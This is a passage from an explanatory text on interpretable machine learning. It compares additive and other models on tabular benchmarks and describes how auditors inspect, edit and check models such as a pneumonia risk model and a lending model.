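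Refaeli and colleagues tested both approaches on nine datasets, allowing continuous features to vary by up to a tenth of a standard deviation. The table shows the average share of features included in an explanation for five of the datasets. The greedy columns show results for the search in listed order.

| Dataset | Sparse model, smallest set | Sparse model, greedy | All-pairs model, strongly sufficient | All-pairs model, greedy |
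|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 21.1% | 55.2% | 38.4% | 72.0% |
| German Credit | 31.3% | 66.3% | 64.9% | 77.7% |
| COMPAS | 19.7% | 31.5% | 50.6% | 50.3% |
| Adult income | 19.5% | 25.7% | 25.7% | 45.2% |
| California Housing | 15.7% | 16.9% | 19.7% | 16.7% |

On HELOC, which has 22 features, the sparse method needed fewer than 5 features on average, and the greedy search needed about 12. The sparse method produced the shortest explanations on all nine datasets. The strongly sufficient explanations were the shortest on only four.

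Part of the gap probably comes from greedy searches that ran out of time. On the sparse HELOC model, the greedy search averaged 2,991 seconds per case, close to the one-hour limit, while the new method averaged 710. On the all-pairs German Credit model, the greedy search finished only 4 of 200 cases. On the sparse model of California Housing, which has just 8 features, the greedy search was about five times as fast as the new method, and its explanations were almost as short.

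The sizes also depend heavily on the allowed range. On the breast cancer data, which has 30 features, the sparse method's explanations averaged 1.6% of the features, or about half a feature. At least half of the explanations must therefore have been empty, meaning that no change within the allowed range could alter the prediction. That is useful to know, but it doesn't tell a patient why the model made the prediction. On heart disease data, allowing the continuous features to take any value seen in training raised the average size of the strongly sufficient explanations from 29% to 61% of the features.

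For one heart patient, the strong method proved that five features, including the type of chest pain and whether exercise caused angina, were enough to keep the prediction of no disease. A greedy search found a set of eight that left out one of the five. Both sets are valid, so two doctors could receive different reasons for the same prediction. The paper adds that no explanation has four or fewer features, but this applies only to strongly sufficient sets, and an ordinary sufficient set could still be smaller.

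The search quickly becomes impractical as modules combine more features. For sparse models of bike rentals, it took an average of 243 seconds with modules of up to two features and 914 seconds with up to three. With up to four, it produced a usable explanation within an hour in only 31.8% of cases.

It is less clear whether real interactions are sparse enough. Refaeli and colleagues trained ordinary networks on two medical datasets, detected the most important interactions, and fitted additive models with only those. The largest groups had three or four features, and the method solved every case. But both datasets are small, and the guarantees apply to the new models, not to the networks they replaced.

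### Guaranteed Shapley values for ordinary networks

Guarantees are also possible for unrestricted networks, but for a different kind of explanation. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that calculates upper and lower bounds on a network's exact Shapley values. Kernel SHAP only estimates these values, and a single run doesn't show how far off the estimate is.

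The algorithm divides the possible sets of known features into groups and uses a verifier's techniques to bound a feature's effect within each group. In the lender's model with the pair module, revealing the late payments adds 1.2 if debt is unknown and 1.8 if it is known. Before any division, the best possible bounds on the Shapley value are therefore 1.2 and 1.8. The algorithm then separates the sets that include debt from those that do not. Each group has a total weight of ½, and the effect is constant within each, so the Shapley value is exactly ½ × 1.2 + ½ × 1.8 = 1.5. A bigger network may need many more divisions, but the bounds are valid at every stage, so the analyst can stop once they are narrow enough.

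Standard software that tries every set of features was faster than Boetius and colleagues' algorithm for up to 20 features (about a million sets), but it ran out of memory beyond that. Their algorithm computed exact values for up to 25 features, taking 316 seconds on the largest such dataset. For a dataset with 60 features, it took 13 seconds to bound every Shapley value to within 10% of the network's output, but it could not reach 1% within the ten-minute limit. On three other datasets with fewer than 60 features, it found no tight bounds. Its speed depends on both the number of features and how nearly linear the network is within each group.

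These guarantees cover only the calculation. The impossibility theorem applies even to exact Shapley values, so an applicant still couldn't rely on them to decide what to change.

The exact values also give researchers a known answer that comes from the model itself, which many synthetic tests lack. Boetius and colleagues used them to compare faster estimators on ordinary networks. LeverageSHAP, a newer method, was more accurate than Kernel SHAP, while another method, TreeMSR, varied widely in accuracy between datasets. Earlier tests of TreeMSR on tree-based models had not revealed this weakness.

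## Measuring what the restricted structure costs in accuracy

A developer who builds the explanation into a model's structure needs to know how much the restriction reduces accuracy. To measure this, the developer can train an additive model and an unrestricted one on the same task and compare their errors.

### Making the comparison fair

The developer should train both models on the same cases and test them on the same held-out cases. In 5-fold cross-validation, for example, the developer divides the data into five parts and holds out each part in turn, so each case is tested once. The developer should also tune both models equally thoroughly, including settings such as the size of the NAM's subnetworks. If a lender tries 200 settings for boosted trees and only the default for a NAM, the accuracy gap will partly reflect the difference in tuning.

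In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built a public leaderboard around these requirements. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, rejecting duplicates, artificial data and data unsuited to random splits. For most models, they try the default settings and 200 random ones, and choose among them by cross-validation within the training data. They repeat this on 9 splits, or on 30 if the dataset has fewer than 2,500 cases, because chance affects results more in small datasets.

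Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, warn that papers introducing a new model can be unintentionally biased towards it. They add that many comparisons use a few hand-picked datasets and no tests of statistical significance. This is a reason to give less weight to the scores in the papers that introduced NAMs and GAMI-Net than to those in later comparisons.

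A difference in accuracy also has to be large compared with its variation between splits to be meaningful. Hu and colleagues split a million mortgage records ten ways and trained four models on each split. The average AUC was 0.861 for XGBoost, 0.856 for GAMI-Lin-T (their own tree-based additive model with pairwise interactions), 0.853 for the EBM and 0.850 for GAMI-Net. The standard deviation between splits was 0.003 for every model, so XGBoost's lead was less than two standard deviations over GAMI-Lin-T and almost four over GAMI-Net. If an analyst drew 1,000 pairs of one troubled and one sound loan, XGBoost would rank about 11 more of them correctly than GAMI-Net.

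Hu and colleagues call the four models comparable. Part of the accuracy gap could come from unequal tuning, since they searched for good settings for XGBoost but used fixed settings for GAMI-Net, agreed with its developers.

### Twelve datasets with default settings

*GAM(e) changer or not?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022) compared five additive designs with six other models on 12 datasets of 205 to 103,904 cases. The additive designs were splines, the EBM, the NAM, GAMI-Net and ExNN (a later version of the 2018 xNN). The other models included XGBoost, random forests and dense networks. Most models ran with their default settings.

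For the seven datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, the researchers reported the F1 score, which is high only if the model finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms. The best additive model's score was never more than 0.012 below that of the best other model. On the five datasets with a numerical outcome, the EBM was always the best additive model and was the best model overall on two of them. The largest gap in RMSE between the EBM and the best other model was 0.019. Zschech and colleagues conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between interpretability and accuracy on tabular data.

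On the bike rental data, the RMSE was 0.060 for the EBM and 0.041 for XGBoost. The gap of 0.019 is large in relative terms, since the EBM's error was 46% higher. The GAMI-Net paper had found a similar gap of 36% between these two models on bike rentals.

The comparison also uses the best of five additive designs, chosen after the test scores were known, and the best design differed between datasets. On the airline customer data it was ExNN, in which each curve can combine all the features. Zschech and colleagues found such curves hardly interpretable when there are many features. Without tuning, the NAM overfitted so badly that its curves were too jagged to read. A developer who commits to one readable design in advance would probably see larger accuracy gaps than the published ones.

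### Simulations with known interactions

Simulated data can show what causes a gap in accuracy, because the researcher knows the formula that generated the data. The table gives mean squared errors from Hu and colleagues' simulations with uncorrelated features. Because of noise in the data, no model could achieve an error below 0.25.

| True formula | Cases | XGBoost | GAMI-Lin-T | GAMI-Net | EBM |
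|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pair interactions | 50,000 | 0.528 | 0.307 | 0.297 | 0.320 |
| 45 pair interactions | 500,000 | 0.349 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.263 |
| Pairs and two three-feature interactions | 50,000 | 0.497 | 0.603 | 0.570 | 0.685 |
| Pairs and two three-feature interactions | 500,000 | 0.337 | 0.559 | 0.553 | 0.570 |

When the formula contained no combinations larger than pairs, all three additive models beat XGBoost, and their lead was larger with less data. A likely reason is that XGBoost has to learn from the data that larger combinations don't matter, while the additive models exclude them by design. Hu and colleagues also helped the additive models by allowing them exactly 45 pairs, a number that a developer with real data would not know.

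The three-feature interactions reversed the result. Ten times as much data cut XGBoost's error by a third but barely helped the additive models. One interaction was half the product of three features, and the other was half the product of two features whenever a third was positive. Together they have a variance of about 0.29 that no sum of single-feature and pair modules can reproduce. Adding the noise gives the additive models a minimum error of about 0.54, which GAMI-Net had nearly reached.

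Correlation between the features changed the ranking again. With a correlation of 0.5 and 50,000 cases, GAMI-Net's error on the same formula was 0.350 and XGBoost's was 0.603. Single-feature and pair modules can capture part of a three-feature effect when the features are correlated. The EBM didn't benefit (its error was 0.953), probably because it freezes its single-feature modules early.

Some accuracy gaps come from the search for interacting pairs rather than from the additive structure. In the simulation with wave-shaped interactions, GAMI-Net missed two of the four true pairs and had an error of 0.445 even with 500,000 correlated cases. GAMI-Lin-T found all four and had an error of 0.271. The risk of missing a pair grows with the number of features because there are more pairs to search.

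These results fit the general pattern in *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), which states that additive models lose accuracy where high-order interactions dominate but remain competitive on tabular data, particularly on small datasets.

### The leaderboards of 2025 and 2026

TabArena rates models with Elo scores, as in chess, based on how often each model has a lower error than the others. A 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91%, and a random forest with default settings is defined to have 1,000 points. Elo doesn't measure the size of wins, so Erickson and colleagues also report "improvability", the average percentage by which the best method's error on each dataset is lower than the model's.

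The EBM was the main additive model in the original 2025 results. After tuning and ensembling (averaging several versions of it), it scored 1,292 points, against 1,532 for LightGBM, a boosted-tree model. At that gap, LightGBM should win about 80% of comparisons between the two. Counting all its versions, the EBM had the lowest error on 2 of the 51 datasets.

Since then, pretrained models have taken the top places on the leaderboard. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes one of them, a large neural network trained in advance on artificial tables. A user gives it the labelled rows of a new table, and it predicts the outcomes of other rows without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives ratings for 99 methods as of the end of October 2026. In these ratings, the pretrained models use their default settings and the others are tuned ensembles.

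| Model | Elo, 13 numerical outcomes | Improvability | Elo, 38 categorical outcomes | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained) | 2,395 | 0.7% | 1,920 | 5.7% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (pretrained) | 2,144 | 2.8% | 1,845 | 9.2% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,521 | 10.2% | 1,400 | 19.0% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,444 | 11.1% | 1,365 | 20.1% |
| EBM (additive with pairs) | 1,150 | 16.4% | 1,302 | 22.1% |
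| Linear or logistic regression | 435 | 38.7% | 1,070 | 32.1% |

As a rough conversion, the EBM's average error is about 7% higher than CatBoost's for numerical outcomes and 4% higher for categorical ones. It is about 16% higher than TabPFN-3.5's for both. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC, so if CatBoost had an AUC of 0.800, a 4% higher error would give the EBM an AUC of 0.792. If TabPFN-3.5 had an AUC of 0.800, a 16% higher error would give the EBM an AUC of 0.768.

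The ratings for numerical outcomes are uncertain because they come from only 13 datasets, and the EBM's confidence interval extends about 190 points below its rating. The EBM entry may be slightly less readable than a single EBM, because an ensemble that averages probabilities instead of log-odds is no longer additive. The 99 methods do not include the NAM or GAMI-Net, so the table does not show how neural modules would have performed.

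Billa and colleagues tested readable models on 137 datasets with numerical outcomes and 79 with yes-or-no outcomes, trying up to 50 settings for each model. For numerical outcomes, the EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best, followed by an additive neural network called IGANN. Linear models came last. For yes-or-no outcomes, the EBM was only slightly ahead, and most models' results overlapped. In simulations, Hu and colleagues also found smaller differences between models for yes-or-no outcomes. They attributed this to noise, since a yes-or-no outcome carries less information about the underlying score. The choice of structure therefore seems to matter less for a lender predicting default than for one predicting the amount of a loss.

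TabArena and the study by Billa and colleagues mainly use random splits, but a lender trains a model on past borrowers to make predictions about future ones. *Beyond IID* (2026) reports that most earlier benchmarks did not account for this difference. It introduces BeyondArena, which adds datasets where the test cases come from a later period or a new group, such as another hospital. Prior Labs reports that tuned ensembles of dense networks still beat TabPFN-3.5 on such data and on very large tables, although size accounts for part of this advantage. The 41 methods that Cheng and colleagues list for BeyondArena include linear models but no EBM or neural additive model, so these results don't show how much accuracy an additive structure loses when conditions change.

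### Is there a trade-off on tabular data?

The idea that simple models predict nearly as well as complex ones is an old one. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Billa and colleagues cite Kruschel and colleagues' more recent comparison of additive models as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

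On the leaderboards, the EBM loses to boosted trees on most datasets and to the best pretrained models on nearly all. These results contradict the claim that readable structure never reduces accuracy. Zschech and colleagues' weaker claim, that the trade-off is not strict, is better supported. Additive models sometimes win, and they have an advantage when data are limited and the real pattern consists of single-feature and pair effects.

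The gap also varies between datasets, so the average is a poor guide to any one project. On the mortgage data, the additive models trailed by at most 0.011 in AUC, and on FICO's credit data even logistic regression performed almost as well as more complicated models. But on the bike data, the additive restriction raised the error by about half.

The measured loss in accuracy also depends on which models are used for comparison. Between the 2025 results and October 2026, the EBM's improvability over all 51 datasets rose from 14.4% to 20.6% because stronger models became available. CatBoost's rose even more, from 7.6% to 16.7%. Pretraining could also help additive models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) mentions GAMformer, a pretrained network that estimates all the curves of an additive model in one pass.

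*General Pitfalls* recommends starting with a linear model or a decision tree, then trying an additive model and then more complex ones, measuring accuracy at each step. A lender that did this could see whether the loss in accuracy comes from forcing straight lines, leaving out interactions between pairs of features or leaving out interactions among larger groups. It could then decide whether the accuracy gained in the last step justifies giving up the curves.

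### Inputs that mean nothing on their own

All these benchmarks use columns that are meaningful individually, unlike the pixels in a photo. Moving the camera slightly changes almost every pixel while the subject stays the same, so a curve for one pixel's brightness could carry very little information about what the photo shows.

Words have some meaning on their own, but adding up a score for each word fails even on very short texts. The scores cannot give "good" and "not bad" positive totals while giving "bad" and "not good" negative ones, for the same reason that a weighted sum cannot compute exclusive or.

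A developer can instead let a network learn concepts from all the inputs together and add up the concepts:

F(x) = b + w₁a₁(x) + w₂a₂(x) + … + wₖaₖ(x)

Here aⱼ(x) is how strongly concept j is present in the case, and wⱼ is its weight. For a photo, the concepts might be fur or wheels. The sum is as exact as in any additive model, but each aⱼ can depend on every input.

Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTab*, apply this idea to tables, using a method that other researchers developed to find readable features inside language models. Training has four steps:

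1. Train an ordinary dense network.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of its last hidden layer. This is a small network that has to reconstruct those outputs from a list of concepts, with a penalty that keeps most concepts at zero in any one case.
3. Freeze both networks and retrain only the final layer, so that it predicts from the reconstruction.
4. Multiply the autoencoder's output weights by those of the final layer. Both steps are linear, so the result is a single weight for each concept and class.

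The concepts have no names at this stage. To name one, the software collects the training cases that activate it most strongly and searches for a short IF-THEN rule that describes them. The rules average 2.4 conditions.

The table shows results on five of the seven datasets. The scores are F1 scores averaged over the classes.

| Dataset | XNNTab | Dense network | XGBoost | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Active concepts per case |
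|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.815 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 28.7 |
| German Credit | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 19 |
| Spam | 0.948 | 0.945 | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 3.3 |
| Forest cover | 0.878 | 0.870 | 0.942 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 115 |
| Gestures | 0.634 | 0.632 | 0.638 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 32 |

Replacing the network's final step with a sum of concepts, as XNNTab does, barely reduced accuracy. XGBoost scored higher than XNNTab on six of the seven datasets. Elhadri and colleagues say that XNNTab outperforms interpretable models, but they compared it only with logistic regression and decision trees, not with an additive model that fits curves. Logistic regression did as well as XNNTab on the credit data. They also compare XNNTab with newer neural networks, but took most of those scores from other papers, which had split the data differently.

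The model's weak point is the link between a concept and its name. In the income data, the rule "female, aged 18 or under, and working 24 hours a week or less" covers only 24% of the 978 people who strongly activate the concept it names. Everyone who matches the rule is in that group, because the software rejects rules that cover anyone outside it. Some active concepts have no rule but still affect the prediction. Elhadri and colleagues call the model "fully interpretable" but acknowledge that the rules are post-hoc and incomplete, and that predictions are harder to understand when many concepts are active.

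Concepts can also overlap. Three concepts in the income data describe unmarried people with limited education who are at most 37, 34 or 31 years old. Many people probably activate all three, so training could divide an effect among these concepts almost arbitrarily, as it could between late payments and late fees.

Suppose the lender used such a model, and a concept named "under 5 years of history and two late payments" added 1.2 to the applicant's score. Another applicant with only one late payment could activate the concept just as strongly and be given the same reason, even though it would be false for them. If the first applicant proved that one of the late payments never happened, nobody could work out the new score from the concept's name. The lender would have to run the network again, as with any black box.

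Naming concepts is even harder for photos and text, because a rule about the brightness of individual pixels would explain nothing. Elhadri and colleagues note that researchers who study language models use another language model to describe each feature. Such a description is a post-hoc explanation, so it needs its own fidelity tests even though the sum of the concepts is exact.

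## Auditing the model

A model can predict well on held-out cases and still be dangerous to use, because those cases contain the same misleading patterns as the training data. Auditors therefore need to inspect what a model has learned as well as measure its accuracy. The best-known example is the pneumonia model mentioned earlier, which gave patients with asthma a low risk of death.

### The pneumonia model

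In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, report that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But the project's researchers decided that the networks were too risky to try on patients and chose logistic regression instead.

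The researchers made this decision because a less accurate model, built by a rule-learning program, contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The data showed this pattern because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care. The networks had almost certainly learned it too. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without the asthma feature, but they were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, for example, a network might rate them as low-risk and recommend against admitting them. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single coefficient that the researchers could see and change.

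Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model with pair modules on another dataset from the project, which had 46 features and covered 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom died. The model had one module for each feature and 10 pair modules. Its AUC of 0.858 was slightly higher than those of logistic regression (0.843), a random forest (0.846) and boosted trees (0.849). The asthma pattern appeared again. The curves also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns that researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care.

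A developer can repair the asthma module by setting it to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Setting it to zero is simple but probably still underestimates the danger, since patients with asthma are at much higher risk if they don't go to hospital. The data can't show how much higher, because most of these patients did go to hospital. Testing on held-out patients can't show whether the repaired model is safer either, because those patients received the same intensive care and a safer model could look less accurate.

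A developer with a black-box model could have found the asthma problem by switching the asthma feature on and off in test cases, but would have had to think of asthma first. With the additive model, a doctor could read all 46 curves and notice problems nobody had thought to test for.

### A procedure in seven steps

An auditor who has the constant and curves of the lender's model, along with a summary of its training data, can work through the following steps. Most of them have a counterpart for a black box.

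1. List the modules and their weight. A common measure, which Zhang and colleagues describe, is the average size of a module's output, ignoring its sign. The lender's late-payment module outputs −0.45 for 60% of borrowers, +0.5 for 30% and +1.2 for 10%, so its average size is 0.54. This measure can miss modules that matter greatly to a few people. A bankruptcy module that adds 3.0 for 1% of borrowers and subtracts 0.03 for everyone else has an average size of only 0.06. Caruana and colleagues therefore suggest combining several measures, including the largest contribution a module can make for anyone. For a black box, the auditor can average the sizes of many borrowers' Shapley values, although these include shares of interactions.

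2. Compare each curve with what experts expect. A credit officer can check whether each effect has the right direction and whether any jumps make sense. In the pneumonia model, the risk jumps at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, but they also say that the jump at 86 could be an artefact. Training the model on other samples would show whether it persists. With a black box, the auditor can plot Shapley values against age, but the points scatter because of interactions, which can hide a small jump.

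3. Look where the data are thin. The pneumonia curve falls after age 100, but few patients were over 95 and the error bars are wide enough to fit a constant risk. The heart-rate curve has a stranger gap. The data contain no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because whoever recorded them treated that range as normal and entered 0. The curve between those values is therefore a guess. Attributions don't show how many similar cases the model learned from, so the auditor of a black box needs the training data as well.

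4. Look for features that stand in for protected traits. This requires knowing which group each person belongs to, at least for a sample. Suppose the average score of recent immigrants is 0.40 higher than that of other applicants. The auditor can calculate the difference for each module, and might find 0.05 from debt, 0.05 from late payments and 0.30 from credit history. The next question would be whether a short history really predicts default among recent immigrants. Average Shapley values also add up to the whole gap, so this step works nearly as well for a black box.

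5. Check pair modules and partition boundaries. In the pneumonia model, the risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest. An auditor who read only the age curve would miss this. In a model with partitions, the auditor can score identical borrowers on either side of each boundary, as in the earlier example of the 5-year threshold. Ordinary Shapley values hide interactions, so the auditor of a black box has to search for them with n-Shapley values or by exchanging feature values between cases.

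6. Correct or remove a module, then retest. Because every module averages zero over the training data, deleting one leaves the average score unchanged. The average probability can still shift slightly, so the developer may have to adjust the constant. The auditor should then check the errors for the people whom the change affects, as well as the overall accuracy. A black box has no module to delete, so the developer usually has to change the data or the training and start the audit again.

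7. Record the changes and monitor the model. The record should include the original model, every edit and the reason for it. Once the model is in use, the auditor can average each module's output over new applicants. If the late-payment average rises from 0 to 0.2, the applicants have changed, and the auditor should check whether the curve still matches how often they default. Average Shapley values can reveal the same change in a black box, provided that the auditor keeps using the original background data.

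This procedure becomes impractical when there are too many modules. Caruana and colleagues also trained a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features and more than 4,000 modules. They examined only the six largest contributions for each of three patients. These are exact local explanations, but they could easily miss a fault like the asthma pattern in another module.

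### Editing a module

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a tool for editing the curves of additive models. Users can select part of a curve and flatten it, replace it with a straight line, force it to rise or fall steadily, or delete its effect. The tool immediately recalculates the model's accuracy, overall and for the affected cases. It also lists the features whose values differ most between those cases and the rest of the data.

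The team used the tool on the pneumonia model with the help of a doctor. They removed the asthma effect, smoothed the sudden rise in risk for patients in their late 80s and stopped the risk from falling after age 100. The last change affected 28 of the 5,000 patients they used for checking, and made the model wrongly predict that two survivors would die. The tool also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women, who live longer than men. The 5,000 patients came from the training data, so a retest would need held-out cases.

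Wang and colleagues also edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The predicted risk dipped for temperatures between 103°F and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether fever medicine worked before treating these children. The team flattened the dip so doctors would not underestimate the danger. But they kept a sudden rise in risk at very high blood pressure, even though most of those readings were probably errors, because they considered a false alarm safer than a missed case. They note that they would make different edits for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

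Experts may disagree about such edits. Seven data scientists tried the tool on a loan model that predicted applicants with almost no debt were less likely to repay than those with moderate debt. Five thought this made sense, since people with little debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the score for these applicants anyway, one of them to avoid penalizing people for having no debt. Another wanted to ask finance experts first.

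One participant thought that the tool's record of edits would help auditors, but warned that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards can't prevent all harmful or malicious edits. An auditor should therefore ask for the original model as well as the edited one.

Even a well-meant edit can fail because of concurvity. If the lender deletes the late-payment module from model B in the late-fee example, the fee module still adds 0.6 for a borrower with two late payments. If the lender then retrains the model without the late-payment feature, the fee module can add the full 1.2, and late payments no longer appear in the explanation.

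The same could happen in the pneumonia model. If a developer removed the asthma feature and retrained, the modules for wheezing and chronic lung disease could learn part of its effect. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that retraining with different features changes the remaining curves. The auditor can check for this by comparing the average scores of patients with and without asthma after the edit and calculating each module's share of the difference, as in step 4. If the lung-disease module still gives patients with asthma an unusually low risk, the edit has not solved the problem. The auditor needs to keep the asthma column for this test, even if the model no longer uses it.

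### The home-lending network

Sudjianto and Zhang show how to inspect a dense network without an additive structure, using the mortgage network whose 62 regions they merged into three. They trained it on a sample of 16,000 mortgages from 2004 to 2014. The data included several observations of each loan, so they put all of a loan's observations in the same set (training, validation or test) to avoid testing the network on loans used to train it.

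They checked whether the effects matched what lenders know about borrowers, as US bank supervisors expect when checking a model's "conceptual soundness". They used the formulas from the Aletheia toolkit to compare each feature's coefficient across regions. As expected, a higher credit score lowered the predicted risk of default, and a larger loan relative to the property's value raised it. These were the two most important features. However, the coefficient charts left out 14 of the 62 regions because they had only one case or only one outcome, so the charts could not show a wrong sign there.

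After merging the regions, Sudjianto and Zhang found that a longer prediction horizon lowered the predicted risk for weak borrowers and raised it for strong ones. They consider this consistent with credit theory, since weak borrowers who keep paying become less likely to default. An expert can find such an explanation convincing without having tested it, so an auditor should check whether the pattern appears in other data.

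The published figures raise three further questions that an auditor should ask about a real model:

- Does the model give realistic probabilities? Fewer than 1% of the original cases were defaults, but Sudjianto and Zhang used equal numbers of defaults and non-defaults to keep the example simple. If the true rate were 1%, a lender would have to subtract about 4.6 from every log-odds score. A score of 0 would then mean a 1% risk instead of 50%.
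- Do the local formulas work only where they should? The formula for the high-risk group had an AUC of 0.680 in that group but only 0.584 over all groups, so assigning a borrower to the wrong group could make the prediction almost useless. The low-risk formula had an AUC of 0.987 in its own group. Because that group is so small, this may be a sign of overfitting.
- Do the records agree? The text gives the original network a test AUC of 0.843, but the tables give 0.832. The merged model's AUC was 0.839, so whether merging improved the model depends on which figure is right.

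An additive model would have made the directions easier to check, because each feature would have had one curve instead of up to 62 coefficients.

### Auditing explanations from outside

Rejected applicants and consumer groups usually have no access to the model and may see only the lender's decisions and explanations. Providers can manipulate post-hoc explanations to make a model look better than it is. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculate how much data outsiders would need to check such explanations.

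A local explanation here consists of a region around a case and a simple classifier that is supposed to match the model inside that region. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that it refuses everyone with a debt-to-income ratio between 44% and 46%, two late payments and about three years of credit history. The error of this explanation is the share of applicants in the region whom the lender actually approves. An auditor sets a maximum acceptable error, γ, and estimates how many of the lender's explanations have a larger error.

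To do this, the auditor needs to see several applicants from the same region. If a region covers one applicant in 10,000, a consumer group that collects 10,000 decisions will find only about one. The difficulty therefore depends on the locality, λ, which is the share of the population that the smallest region covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe an auditing method that needs at most about

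1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here ε₁ is the relative error that the auditor allows in the threshold γ, and ε₂ is the error allowed in the final estimate. With γ and both tolerances at 0.1 and λ at 0.0001, this comes to about 100 million cases. They also prove that no method can avoid the problem. For every auditor, there are a model and a set of explanations that require a number of cases roughly proportional to 1/λ.

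The region an explanation covers can become extremely small when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give the example of data on three nested spheres, with the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. Suppose an explanation uses a linear classifier inside a ball around a point on the outer sphere. Either the classifier is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in the ball, or the ball covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. That limit is one case in nine with 3 features, but less than one in a billion with 20.

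These results don't apply to every audit. SHAP falls outside the framework because its values don't define a region or a local classifier. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think some explanations for tabular data with few features can be audited. An auditor who could run the model on invented cases could place as many of them as needed in one region. This supports their conclusion that outside auditors need more access to the model. They add that an explanation that passes this test could still mislead in other ways.

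If the lender published its constant and curves, applicants could recalculate their own scores. If the published model's scores differed from the lender's for more than 1% of applicants, a random sample of 300 would have at least a 95% chance of including a mismatch (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), regardless of the number of features. Publishing a dense network's weights would allow the same check, but outsiders still could not interpret the network.

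### Whether people notice the faults

An auditor with complete access to a readable model can still overlook its faults. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists look for problems in an income dataset and a model trained on it. Six participants used charts from an explainable boosting machine, and five used SHAP charts of a boosted-tree model. The researchers based the problems on interviews with other data scientists about their work.

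| Problem | How the researchers included it | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | They replaced the ages of 10% of high earners with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Old data | They asked whether a model of 1994 incomes would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | They gave federal employees three different labels | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | They included education in two forms | 3 of 11 |
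| Arbitrary ranges | They grouped working hours into wide ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Too few examples | They asked for improvements based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the 6 problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the artificial spike at age 38 in the additive model's chart but trusted the chart too much to question it, commenting, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

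Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Those with charts of the additive model answered more questions about the charts correctly and reported less mental effort than those with SHAP charts. About half of all participants saw scrambled charts that made the least important features appear the most important. The scrambled charts lowered confidence in the model, especially among those with additive charts. But few in any group mentioned specific suspicions, and about two-thirds of participants overall rated the model as ready to use. No more than 6% could accurately describe what the scores on any of the charts meant.

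The survey is evidence that additive charts are easier to read than SHAP charts. However, the two groups also saw different models and chart designs, and some of the researchers had helped develop the additive software. The survey doesn't show that easier charts lead to better decisions about whether to use a model.

A readable model can even make people less likely to notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear regression that used either two or eight features. Some could see its coefficients, while others saw it as a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments, with the same predictions for nearly all of them, so the experiments could isolate the effect of the model's presentation.

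People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box followed theirs, even though following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who did not.

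Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra information distracted people from the unusual apartment. In their third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before seeing the model, and those with visible coefficients corrected its mistakes better than similar groups had before. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual. The participants were members of the public checking individual predictions, so the results apply more directly to staff who use a model every day than to auditors studying its curves. Still, both remedies would be easy to add to an audit. Experts could write down the effects they expect before they see the curves, and the software could flag unusual cases.

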